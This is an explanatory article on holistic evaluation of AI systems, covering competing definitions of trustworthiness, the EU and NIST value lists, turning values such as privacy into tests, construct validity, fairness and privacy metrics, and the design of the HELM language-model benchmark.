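# Holistic evaluation of AI systems against multiple values and stakeholder expectations

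## What does it mean to call an AI system trustworthy?

Holistic evaluation of an AI system means judging it on many values at once, in the situations where each value matters, and stating which values and situations the judgement leaves out. A value is something people think a system should respect or promote, such as fairness, privacy or a user's autonomy. It has long been common in machine learning to rank systems by a single number instead, most often accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. People often call a system that does well on the wider judgement "trustworthy", but they disagree about what the word means. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper that grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the disagreement to different worldviews rather than to a technical gap.

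A hospital example illustrates what a single number, such as accuracy, can miss. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes an emergency department where an AI system sorts incoming patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the patients no longer resemble those in the developers' data. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce disparities by age, and adds explanations of what would have had to differ for a patient to get another priority. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Clinicians who review the charts then find that the explanations for different patients have become too empty to use when talking to families. The provider answers that accuracy is stable, but some clinicians say they no longer trust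 the system.

Ferrario names no hospital and gives no figures, so the case is an illustration rather than evidence. Later in the paper, Ferrario mentions a drop in accuracy, so the provider's assurance may be wrong. But the answer would miss the point even if it were true. Suppose the system sorts 1,000 patients and gets 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. If 100 of the patients are over eighty and all 50 errors fall on them, the system is wrong about half of the oldest patients, but its accuracy is still 95%. The accuracy would also be the same if the explanations were useless, or if nobody could say who last altered the system.

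### Some basic vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and most chatbots run on models trained this way. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one good answer is only weak evidence that it will answer well again.

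An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, such as a language model with access to a browser, a mailbox or a company's files. Evaluators have to check the steps an agent took as well as the result, because it could book the right flight but send the traveller's passport details to a stranger along the way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and scoring rules that evaluators apply in the same way to many models. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number or grade, such as accuracy or the gap between error rates for older and younger patients. When answers are free text and there is no answer key, evaluators often use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. An automated judge is fast and cheap, but its mistakes and preferences affect the score.

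### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that a person takes towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. Either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) calls trust "warranted" only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Its example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A company with a large budget may produce both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often occur together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would still trust it if someone made the model worse without the user knowing.

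Jacovi and Miller propose a test of whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, then change how well it works, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle. They then measure trust again, and the size of the change indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller describe this area of research as underdeveloped, but they point to an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without warrant.

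Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused. High trust reported in a survey is therefore evidence about the users, and an evaluator can learn rather little about the system from it unless someone has also checked what that trust depends on.

### The ISO/IEC definition

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition appears in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary (TS 5723:2022) that covers information technology in general, not only AI. According to the responsible working group's web page, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), an advisory group that met between December 2018 and September 2019 based the wording on submissions from other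 committees. In October 2026, the vocabulary was still in force, and a companion standard on concepts, ISO/IEC 31303, had reached the draft stage.

"Ability" in the definition concerns what a system can do, so a clean record is evidence of trustworthiness but not the same thing. For example, a triage system may have a clean record only because it has not yet faced an outbreak.

A stakeholder, broadly defined, is anyone who uses an AI system, is responsible for it, or is affected by it. In the hospital, stakeholders include clinicians, managers, patients who never use the system, and patients' families, and these groups' expectations can conflict.

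"Verifiable" is the most demanding of the four words in the ISO/IEC definition. According to a note to the definition, it includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A system therefore falls short if its owner lets nobody examine it, even if it would meet every expectation. Philosophers mostly don't require verifiability. In their view, a person can be perfectly trustworthy even when all the available evidence suggests otherwise.

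A further note lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness, from accountability to usability. They include accuracy but not fairness, although ISO/IEC offer the list only "for instance" and add that the relevant characteristics depend on the context, sector and product. What counts as trustworthy therefore depends mostly on "expectations", a word with two meanings.

### Which expectations count?

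To expect something can mean to predict it or to hold that it ought to happen. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may well predict that he will bring them tomorrow, and they may be disappointed if he does not. But John does not owe them sandwiches, so they have no grounds to feel betrayed. Their expectation is predictive because it rests on past experience, whereas a normative expectation rests on a norm that gives the other party a duty.

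ISO/IEC do not say, in the definition or its notes, whether the expectations are predictive or normative. The predictive reading gives absurd results. Clinicians who have learned that the triage system ranks old people too low will predict that it will do so again, and when it does, this reliably bad system will count as trustworthy because it met their expectations. So the definition makes sense only if the expectations are normative.

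Defining trustworthiness as verifiably meeting stakeholders' expectations still leaves hard cases, because expectations can be too low, ill-informed or unjust. Families who have never had an explanation from a hospital may not think they are owed one, so a system that gives none will not disappoint them. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a checked database will hold it to a standard it cannot meet, while another who doesn't know that the company stores what they type will have no expectations about that storage. A landlord may think a tenant-screening program should reject applicants from a particular ethnic group, and a program that verifiably does so meets that stakeholder's expectation.

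The seller's influence is harder to spot. European law ties much of the assessment of a high-risk AI system to its "intended purpose". According to the definition Ferrario quotes, this is the use that the provider intends and specifies in its own documentation. The law also imposes requirements that the provider cannot avoid through what it writes there. Outside such rules, a company can set itself a low standard by promising little, or shape its customers' expectations through good marketing.

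One remedy is to count only legitimate expectations, meaning those a person is entitled to hold. This would exclude the landlord's expectation and replace the chatbot user's with what someone who understood the system could reasonably demand. The seller's brochure would no longer set the standard on its own. Excluding expectations doesn't help when people expect too little, so evaluators would also have to count what people are entitled to expect but don't.

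Requiring expectations to be legitimate and informed is an addition to the ISO/IEC text, and both terms need interpretation. Someone has to decide which expectations are legitimate, and whether to judge them by the law, a professional code, an explicit promise, the system's purpose, or morality at large. These norms can conflict, since a practice can be lawful and still unjust. It is also unclear how much a person must know for their expectation to count as informed. The more knowledge evaluators require, the more experts' expectations replace those of the people affected. Verifiability doesn't settle these questions, because a test can establish whether a system explains its decisions to patients, but not whether patients have a right to an explanation.

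Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, a talk at Oxford, proposes replacing expectations about a system's outputs with the protected interests of citizens. This deals well with low expectations, since people have an interest in their privacy whether or not they have thought about it. However, it leaves open who decides what those interests are.

### Trustworthiness as meeting obligations

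Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its function. A system is maximally trustworthy for a task if its disposition to meet its function-based obligations for that task is as strong as it can be. The further it is from that maximum, the less trustworthy it is. Calling a system trustworthy without naming a task means that it comes close enough to the maximum on all the tasks that matter in the context, and the context also determines how close is enough.

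A design function comes from the designer's intentions, while an etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives, for example, have the etiological function of cutting because people found it useful that they cut things and so kept making them. When the two functions differ, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one, so a seller can't make a system trustworthy just by promising little. Their example is a cancer-diagnosis system designed so that it cannot recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as its designer planned, but it is less trustworthy than its rivals because such systems exist because they find tumours.

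The account also gives a reason why a value belongs on an official list for one kind of system but not another. It holds that a credit-scoring system should be explainable because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score, but that a diagnostic system need not be particularly explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. The second claim is contestable, since a patient who cannot follow the reasoning may still want to know which scan it rests on.

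Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that Simion and Kelp's account extends beyond cases like cancer diagnosis. The test case in the exchange is YouTube's recommender system, which Carter describes as optimised to keep people watching. If it did this perfectly and also spread conspiracy theories, it would still seem to meet all its obligations, and so, on their account, to be as trustworthy as a system can be.

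Kelp and Simion accept most of this. They reply that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who carries out a killing swiftly when the boss orders one. In their view, moral norms apply to the people who decide whether and how to use the recommender, not to the recommender itself. They also reject Rune Nyrup's alternative, which derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. They think this would place moral duties on factory machinery.

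The reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" less useful for evaluating systems. If a trustworthy recommender can do great harm to the public, the public needs another word for what it wants to know. The ISO/IEC definition avoids this problem because members of the public are stakeholders, and their expectations need not derive from the recommender's purpose. General-purpose systems also pose a practical difficulty, since a chatbot that people use for homework, legal letters and company has no single function, and a new type of system has little history of success to appeal to.

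### Trustworthiness as keeping a contract

Jacovi and Miller define trustworthiness in terms of a contract, which can be any useful behaviour that people are to count on in a particular context, such as not discriminating by race. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model if they perceive it as trustworthy to the contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. If the person sees no risk, there is no trust. Contracts may be implicit in everyday life, but Jacovi and Miller insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system must make the contract explicit.

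Jacovi and Miller conclude that when people speak of trusting a model to be correct, they want access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Average accuracy does not show this pattern. For example, a model that is right in 50% of cases on a yes-or-no task does no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the model is mostly right about one group of people and mostly wrong about another, a user can tell when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

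The obvious worry is who sets the terms of the contract. Simion and Kelp raise it against Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, a forerunner of the contract account. If a system's commitments come from its design plan, then the diagnostic system that misses simple tumours keeps all its commitments, and so would one designed to crash whenever it encountered such a tumour. Hawley also allows a person to be trustworthy by taking on few commitments. Applied to machines, this would favour a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere.

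This problem affects Jacovi and Miller's account less than Hawley's, because they do not tie contracts to the designer's plan. They take their examples of useful contracts from the European Commission's guidelines, and they count social contracts as well as written ones. Evaluators can therefore use the account to specify a contract by system, behaviour and context, but they need other sources to decide which contracts a system should have to keep.

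### Can anyone trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that the whole discussion starts from a mistake, because people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does, but Ryan argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive. On the affective account of trust, the trusted party acts out of goodwill, and AI systems feel nothing towards the people who depend on them. On the normative account, the trusted party acts on a commitment and can rightly be blamed if it fails, and no AI system can bear moral responsibility. AI systems do satisfy the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction and disregards motives, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance. People rely on a lift in the same way, and when it is out of order they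 are disappointed but do not think it has betrayed them.

His practical concern is that calling machines trustworthy moves responsibility away from the people who build and use them. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making system causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to avoid responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy.

Kelp and Simion answer this line of argument in their reply to another critic, Fei Song. They argue that if betrayal differs from disappointment in the kind of expectation involved, as the sandwich example suggests, then AI systems can betray people, because functions give rise to normative expectations. They also argue that if machines cannot betray anyone, then people who say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust the neighbour's wreck are all mistaken, and that this needs explaining. They add that patients may refuse to rely on a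 diagnostic system they do not trust, however good it is. The appeal to ordinary speech is the weakest of these arguments, since Ryan is willing to say that such people have misplaced their trust.

Others look for a position in between. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, requires the technology to be reliable and the people around it to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every part works. Like Song, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust*, place trustworthiness in a network in which people play a fundamental role, rather than in the artefact alone. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Trusting*, would still speak of trust in AI, but treat it and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Their notion of trust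 in AI includes the ethical aspects of a system's design and use.

For the purposes of evaluation, much of this dispute is about the word "trustworthy". The ISO/IEC definition does not require goodwill, and evaluators can test whether a system meets functional expectations even if Ryan would call this reliance. His point about responsibility still holds, because an evaluation is incomplete unless it identifies who is responsible when the system fails. The ISO/IEC definition at least allows for this, since it applies to organisations as well as products.

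The dispute also has a legal side. Ferrario argues that the European Union's AI Act takes its approach to trustworthiness from the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, and that these guidelines rest on a "non-trivial assumption" that people can place trust in AI systems themselves. Ferrario shares this assumption, but Ryan had attacked the guidelines for it six years earlier. Ferrario's claim is about the guidelines, not the wording of the Act, though the Act's preamble states that the Act should take the guidelines into account. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A regulator could enforce all of these without deciding whether it is possible to trust an AI system.

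### Goodhart's law

Whichever account is right, an evaluator has to choose something to measure. Jacovi and Miller list three conditions for a meaningful result: the test data must represent the real cases, those cases must not change much over time, and the metric must represent the contract, so that a system passes if and only if it can keep the contract. The last condition can hold when an evaluator chooses the metric but fail later because people have started optimizing for it.

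Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A toy example shows how the damage happens. A developer has ten weeks to improve the triage system and divides them between accuracy and usable explanations. Patients need both, so suppose the benefit to them is the product of the weeks spent on each, or w × (10 − w) when w weeks go to accuracy. With one week on accuracy the benefit is 9, and with five weeks it is 25. Over this range accuracy and benefit rise together, so accuracy looks like a good measure of how well the system serves patients. But if a hospital pays for accuracy alone, the developer will keep shifting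 weeks to it, and accuracy will keep improving while the benefit falls back to 9 at nine weeks and to zero at ten.

A milder effect appears even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose each system's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a system with score m is then m × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, the expected quality is half the score. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring system still does better on average than one who picks at random, but the system's quality is on average lower than its score, and the gap grows with the score.

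Only the ten-week toy example involves real harm, and it depends on the metric leaving out something valuable. More metrics make such neglect easier to see, but only for values somebody has thought to measure.

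## Which values are assessed, and how is a value turned into a test?

Nobody can test a system against every value that people hold, so evaluators usually start from an existing list. Public bodies in Europe and the United States have each published a list with seven entries. The two lists overlap a good deal, but an evaluator who follows one will check some things that the other doesn't cover.

### The European and American lists

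The European list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The group published a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), says AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements. The group later turned these requirements into a self-assessment list, ALTAI.

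The American list is part of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote the framework because a 2020 law directed it to. It consulted companies and the public through workshops and comments on two drafts.

| European requirement (2019) | Closest NIST characteristics (2023) |
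|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate entry |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry |
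| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

The two lists cover mostly the same values. Both include reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, accountability and people's ability to understand the system. But they group these values differently. NIST has three entries for what the European group treats as one, technical robustness and safety. If an evaluator gave every entry equal weight, these technical properties would make up three-sevenths of the result under NIST's list and one-seventh under the European one.

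NIST's list of seven characteristics has no separate entry for human oversight or for effects on society and the environment. The framework's summary mentions risks to the planet and names sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI, but someone who works through the seven characteristics will find no heading for a system's energy use. Neither list has an entry for contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision, although the European group asks for accessible redress under accountability.

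In July 2026, the Commission was still publishing the 2019 guidelines, with no later version. NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* in August 2026. The White House had told the agency, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a companion document aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. If NIST follows the White House's instruction, the two lists will probably differ more on the environment. The effect on the fairness entry is harder to predict, because developers can look for harmful bias whether or not the framework mentions diversity.

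### Values in a circle

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges eleven values in a circle to show which ones conflict, which a list doesn't show. The layout comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which places ten personal values so that those sharing a motive are next to each other and those that compete are on opposite sides.

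Their circle has two dimensions. The first runs from conservation (privacy, security and performance) to openness (transparency and explainability). The second runs from universalism to individual empowerment. Universalism covers fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest, and aims for a system that treats everyone alike and serves society. Individual empowerment covers contestability, human control and human agency, which let people resist the system's decisions about them. These two ends can conflict. In the hospital triage case, a patient who successfully contests a low priority moves ahead of other patients whom the same rule had ranked higher.

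Yurrita and colleagues illustrate the first dimension with an imaginary system that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. Its developers want to explain refusals, and some explanation methods compare the applicant with people in the training data. But those people's medical histories are confidential, so a better explanation for the applicant can reduce their privacy. Explainability and privacy are on opposite sides of the circle, which should prompt the developers to look for the conflict before they choose a method.

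The circle is less helpful for finding conflicts between neighbouring values. Privacy and performance both belong to conservation, yet one standard way to protect privacy is to add random noise, which makes a system less accurate. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, say developers can set this trade-off with a single parameter. A team that relied on the circle alone might check privacy against explainability but not against accuracy.

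The positions on the circle come from Yurrita and colleagues' reading of documents on AI ethics, starting with a review of principles from governments, companies and civil society. They don't claim their eleven values are universal, and they say the framework's validity and consistency still need testing across different uses. They leave out accountability because they want to judge systems rather than the organisations behind them.

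The framework is meant for discussions among developers, auditors, domain experts and the people the system makes decisions about. Yurrita and colleagues looked for tools that would let each group examine a given value. They found many that help developers and auditors examine fairness, but far fewer that explain fairness to the people affected by the decisions. They found no privacy tools for domain experts, so the doctors in the insurance example would have had no ready-made way to inspect how the system handles medical data.

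### Intended, embodied and realised values

Researchers who write about trustworthiness concentrate on fewer values than either official list contains. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They started with 235 papers from 2018 to 2025 that use the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that contribute to understanding it. Transparency was an intended value in 26 of these, fairness in 19, accountability in 12, privacy in eight, and security and human oversight in five each. The reviewers found only three that mention safety as a dimension of trustworthiness.

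These counts partly reflect where the reviewers looked. The three most common values are fairness, accountability and transparency, which give FAccT its name. Researchers who work on safety or security may publish elsewhere or never use the word "trustworthiness". So the review is better evidence about these two communities than about AI research as a whole.

Its more useful contribution for an evaluator is a distinction taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. An intended value is one that a system's makers aim to serve. An embodied value is one that they have built into the design. A realised value is one that the system serves in practice. Suppose a company wants its medical chatbot to protect privacy and says so in its policy. Privacy is then an intended value. It is also embodied if the chatbot checks who is asking before it opens a record and deletes conversations on schedule. But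 if a receptionist copies patients' conversations into an unprotected spreadsheet, privacy is not realised.

Each of the three requires different evidence. A policy document shows what the company intends, and a laboratory test can show what the design does under test conditions. Only observation in the clinic can show whether patients' information stays private. Even then, luck or careful staff may have contributed to the outcome, which is why van de Poel doesn't judge a design by its outcomes alone.

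Mehrotra and colleagues report a significant gap between intended values and the other two kinds. They give examples, such as explanations that leave users with an unjustified belief in a system's trustworthiness, but they don't measure how large or common the gap is. One paper they reviewed concerns China's social credit system, whose intended values are honesty and trust. A person can accept that these are the intended values and still object to the system, so an evaluator has to ask whether the intended values are the right ones as well as whether the system serves them.

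The reviewers also found it hard to sort papers consistently. Three of them independently coded a quarter of the papers, and their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After two months of discussion and recoding, it reached 0.91. If experts need that much discussion to agree on what a paper is about, two evaluators working separately may well understand "transparency" or "accountability" differently.

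### From a value to a number

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a scheme with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the group wanted a rating for AI systems inspired by the energy-efficiency labels on household appliances. The scheme makes it easier to see where an evaluator makes choices in turning a value such as "privacy" into a figure in a report.

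Consider a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a clinic and can look up their records. The value is privacy. To test it, an evaluator first has to say what privacy requires here, and each requirement is a criterion. Yurrita and colleagues list six for privacy:

- people consent to the use of their data
- the system's makers protect the data
- people can restrict what happens to their data
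- people can correct it
- people can have it erased
- people can see it

Suppose the evaluator picks the second and narrows it to this: the chatbot must not disclose one patient's record to somebody else.

An indicator shows how well the system meets the criterion. Here it could be how readily the chatbot gives out details to people with no right to them. An observable is what the evaluator records, such as how many of 1,000 scripted attempts get a reply containing a detail from another patient's record.

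The evaluator still has to decide whether all 1,000 attempts should be plain requests or whether some testers should pretend to be a patient's doctor or worried daughter. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a disclosure. If a neighbour asks about Mrs Jones and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss her HIV medication, it has refused the request but also revealed her diagnosis. An automated judge instructed to look for refusals would probably mark this reply as a success.

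Yurrita and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that a system meets a criterion: figures, practices during development or use, and documents that tell people how the system works. For privacy they list no figures, only practices and documents, such as a written declaration of consent, a statement of how long the company keeps data, and a form for complaints. A clinic could have all of these in place while its chatbot gave patients' records to anyone who asked. Yurrita and colleagues list defences against attempts to extract personal data under security, so an evaluator who looked only at the privacy entry would miss them.

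### Two reasonable tests, two different winners

Two evaluators can agree on the value, the criterion and the test, and still rank two systems in opposite orders. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two chatbots face the same 1,000 attempts to obtain another patient's record. Each record holds ten details.

| Invented results | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that led to a disclosure | 20 | 50 |
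| Details disclosed each time | 10 | 1 |
| Total details disclosed | 200 | 50 |

A discloses something in 2% of attempts and B in 5%, but A discloses four times as many details. An evaluator will therefore prefer A if they count disclosures and B if they count details. Either choice is reasonable, because a single fact, such as somebody being a patient at an addiction clinic, can be enough to break confidentiality, but a stranger can do more damage with a complete record than with a single appointment date.

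The disagreement is about how harm grows with the number of details disclosed. Suppose a disclosure of k details does harm equal to k raised to the power a. The total harm is then 20 × 10^a for A and 50 for B. With a = 0 every disclosure is equally harmful, and with a = 1 harm is proportional to the number of details. The two chatbots tie when 10^a = 2.5, or a is about 0.4. A is better below that value and B is better above it.

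More attempts would make both counts more precise but wouldn't determine *a*, which depends on what patients stand to lose. The evaluator therefore needs to ask patients about this or defend an assumption about it. Readers can't see that assumption if a report gives only a "privacy score", but they can apply their own if it gives both counts.

The ranking could change again under another criterion. If A erases a patient's data on request and B keeps it for ten years, a patient worried about the company holding their data has a reason to prefer A, regardless of what either chatbot tells strangers.

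### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the value it is named after. The term comes from the social sciences, where researchers have to infer things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or depression, from answers and behaviour. Fairness and privacy pose much the same problem. Mehrotra and colleagues credit Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach with introducing this approach to measurement to AI in 2021.

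If the disclosure test gives nearly the same result every time, it is reliable, but it may not be valid, because it could be measuring something other than what it is meant to measure. Social scientists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, which the chatbot example illustrates.

One check is whether the test covers the whole value. Suppose a third chatbot, C, refuses every request. It discloses nothing, so it gets a perfect score and beats both A and B on either count. But it fails one of the six criteria for privacy, access to one's own data, because it also refuses patients who ask to see their own records. The evaluator could fix the test by including requests from patients who are entitled to an answer.

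Another check is whether the score mostly tracks something other than the value. If many chatbots took the disclosure test and their scores closely followed how often they refuse harmless questions, the test would largely be measuring caution. A valid score should also agree with other good evidence about the value, such as what privacy specialists find when they examine the same chatbots by hand. It should also help predict later behavior, so chatbots with worse scores should go on to cause more leaks in clinics.

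Researchers rarely report checks of this kind. Mehrotra and colleagues looked for verification (confirming with objective evidence that a system has the properties in question) and validation (confirming this under real conditions of use). They found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers, though they later understate this count by saying that nearly half of the papers lack them. Five of the other nine papers relied on surveys. One of these five reported an experiment in which 300 people made decisions with an AI system's help while the researchers studied how trust develops, erodes and recovers, which provides evidence about people's trust in the system rather than its trustworthiness.

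The same confusion affects tests of transparency. According to McCormack and Bendechache, researchers often judge a new explanation method by asking users how much they trust the system, and trust tends to rise as explanations improve. But users may also believe a fluent explanation that is wrong, so their trust may be unwarranted. A test that asked users to predict the system's next error would be harder to pass with an explanation that was merely pleasing.

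Treating evaluation as measurement in the social-science sense involves checking a test against specialists' judgements and later events. This takes much longer than writing a set of questions, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The checks also can't settle every question. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given explainability score represents. Validation can show that C's perfect score is misleading, but it can't determine whether the evaluator should count disclosures or details.

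Mehrotra and colleagues therefore want developers to explain why they chose their attributes and metrics and how they ranked and combined them. They doubt that companies will volunteer evidence against their own products, because it would hurt sales. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to choose the tests, or at least to see the results the company decided not to publish.

### Which values have metrics?

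McCormack and Bendechache searched for metrics and other criteria for each of the seven European requirements. They drew on 63 publications and found far more criteria for some requirements than for others.

| European requirement | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Many metrics, mostly comparing results across groups; none for inclusive design |
| Technical robustness and safety | Many, including success rates of simulated attacks and ratings of possible failures |
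| Privacy and data governance | Some for privacy and data leakage; fewer for governance |
| Transparency | Few; mostly questions and checks for documents |
| Human agency and oversight | Few; mostly questions about control, training and user satisfaction |
| Accountability | Hardly any; mostly checks for records and procedures |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |

Values tend to have many metrics when researchers can study them with a dataset and a computer. Anyone with a system's decisions and the ages of the people concerned can compare error rates for old and young people, and anyone who can query the system can test it with attacks. To assess accountability, researchers would have to find out how an organisation responds to complaints, and to assess societal well-being, they might have to follow a profession or a town for years.

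The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. Its search terms included "bias", "fairness", "explainability" and "transparency", but no word for privacy, safety, accountability or the environment. Researchers can also file the same metric under different values. The survey found no metrics for environmental well-being, but Yurrita and colleagues list several ways of estimating energy consumption, which they put under performance as a matter of efficiency.

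Having many metrics doesn't settle what to measure either. Yurrita and colleagues list eight definitions of fairness and note that a system can't satisfy some of them at the same time. Suppose a triage system assesses 100 older and 100 younger patients, and 50 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones need urgent care. A perfect system gives high priority to exactly those 70 people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies any definition that requires equal error rates. But it violates demographic parity, which requires the same proportion of each group to get high priority, because it gives high priority to 50% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. It could achieve parity only by misclassifying at least some patients.

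Equal error rates alone don't make a system fair. A system that is wrong about half of the patients in each group has equal error rates but serves every group badly. Yurrita and colleagues make a similar point and decline to set a threshold for an acceptable result, because it depends on the application. McCormack and Bendechache describe a metric for loan approval, the Alternate World Index, whose designers do suggest levels at which they consider accuracy and fairness balanced. A bank could use these levels immediately, but it would also be accepting the designers' view of how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

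Differential privacy, a privacy metric with an unusually exact meaning, limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system produces. In the standard definition, the probability of any given result with a person's data included is at most e^ε times its probability without that data, and vice versa. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer can learn very little about whether the person was in the data. With ε = 5 it is about 148, and the guarantee is weak. A lower ε requires more noise, which usually reduces accuracy, so there is a trade-off between two values that the circle of values places next to each other.

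This precise guarantee doesn't cover most of what could go wrong with the medical chatbot, because it applies only to the training data. If a developer trains a model with a very low ε and then connects it to the clinic's records to answer patients' questions, the chatbot may still reveal Mrs Jones's record to her neighbour.

When a value has no metric, evaluators mostly ask about procedure instead. McCormack and Bendechache report proposals to ask whether a company documents its decisions, whether experts took part in the design, and whether staff have been trained to use the system. Such questions are easy to ask and can reveal serious neglect. But a company can truthfully say that experts took part even if they attended one meeting and nobody took their advice, so an evaluator would also need to see what changed as a result of their involvement.

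## What have benchmarks with many metrics found?

For values that have metrics, researchers can test dozens of models in one study. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University. Later teams followed its approach and added more values, and some deliberately tried to make the models fail. The results of these studies also let researchers check the main claim behind this work, that extra metrics reveal something accuracy doesn't.

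### HELM's design

Liang and colleagues think a holistic evaluation has broad coverage and lists its gaps, measures several values in each use, and tests every model under the same conditions.

Each use is a scenario, made up of a task, a subject area and a language. HELM has 16 core scenarios, all in English. Nine are sets of questions, on material ranging from web searches to film scripts. The other seven are two sets of search tasks, two sets of news articles to summarise, film reviews to sort into positive and negative, online comments to check for abuse, and a mixed collection of eleven sorting tasks, such as working out what a bank customer is asking about. In each scenario, Liang and colleagues tried to measure seven things:

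- accuracy, which for longer answers means how closely the text matches a reference answer
- calibration, meaning whether the model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%
- robustness, meaning whether it copes with typos and similar changes
- fairness, meaning whether it does equally well when the dialect or the people mentioned change
- bias, meaning whether its own text over-represents some groups or links them to stereotyped jobs
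- toxicity, meaning how often it produces abusive text
- efficiency, meaning how much time and computing power it needs

They made this list by collecting 32 desirable qualities from the topics that AI conferences cover, then keeping those they could measure without knowing how a developer had built the model or where people would use it. This ruled out privacy, explainability, accountability and human oversight, among others. The list therefore depends partly on what outsiders can measure, a limit similar to the uneven supply of metrics that McCormack and Bendechache found for the European requirements.

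HELM covers 98 of the 112 possible pairs of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics. Eight of the 14 missing pairs would measure bias or toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text of its own. The other six would measure calibration, robustness or fairness in the two summarisation scenarios. Liang and colleagues left some pairs out because they doubted that the result would be valid. For example, it is hard to say how a long summary should change when the article contains typos.

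"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no dataset in common. HELM raised the figure to 96%. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, with about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

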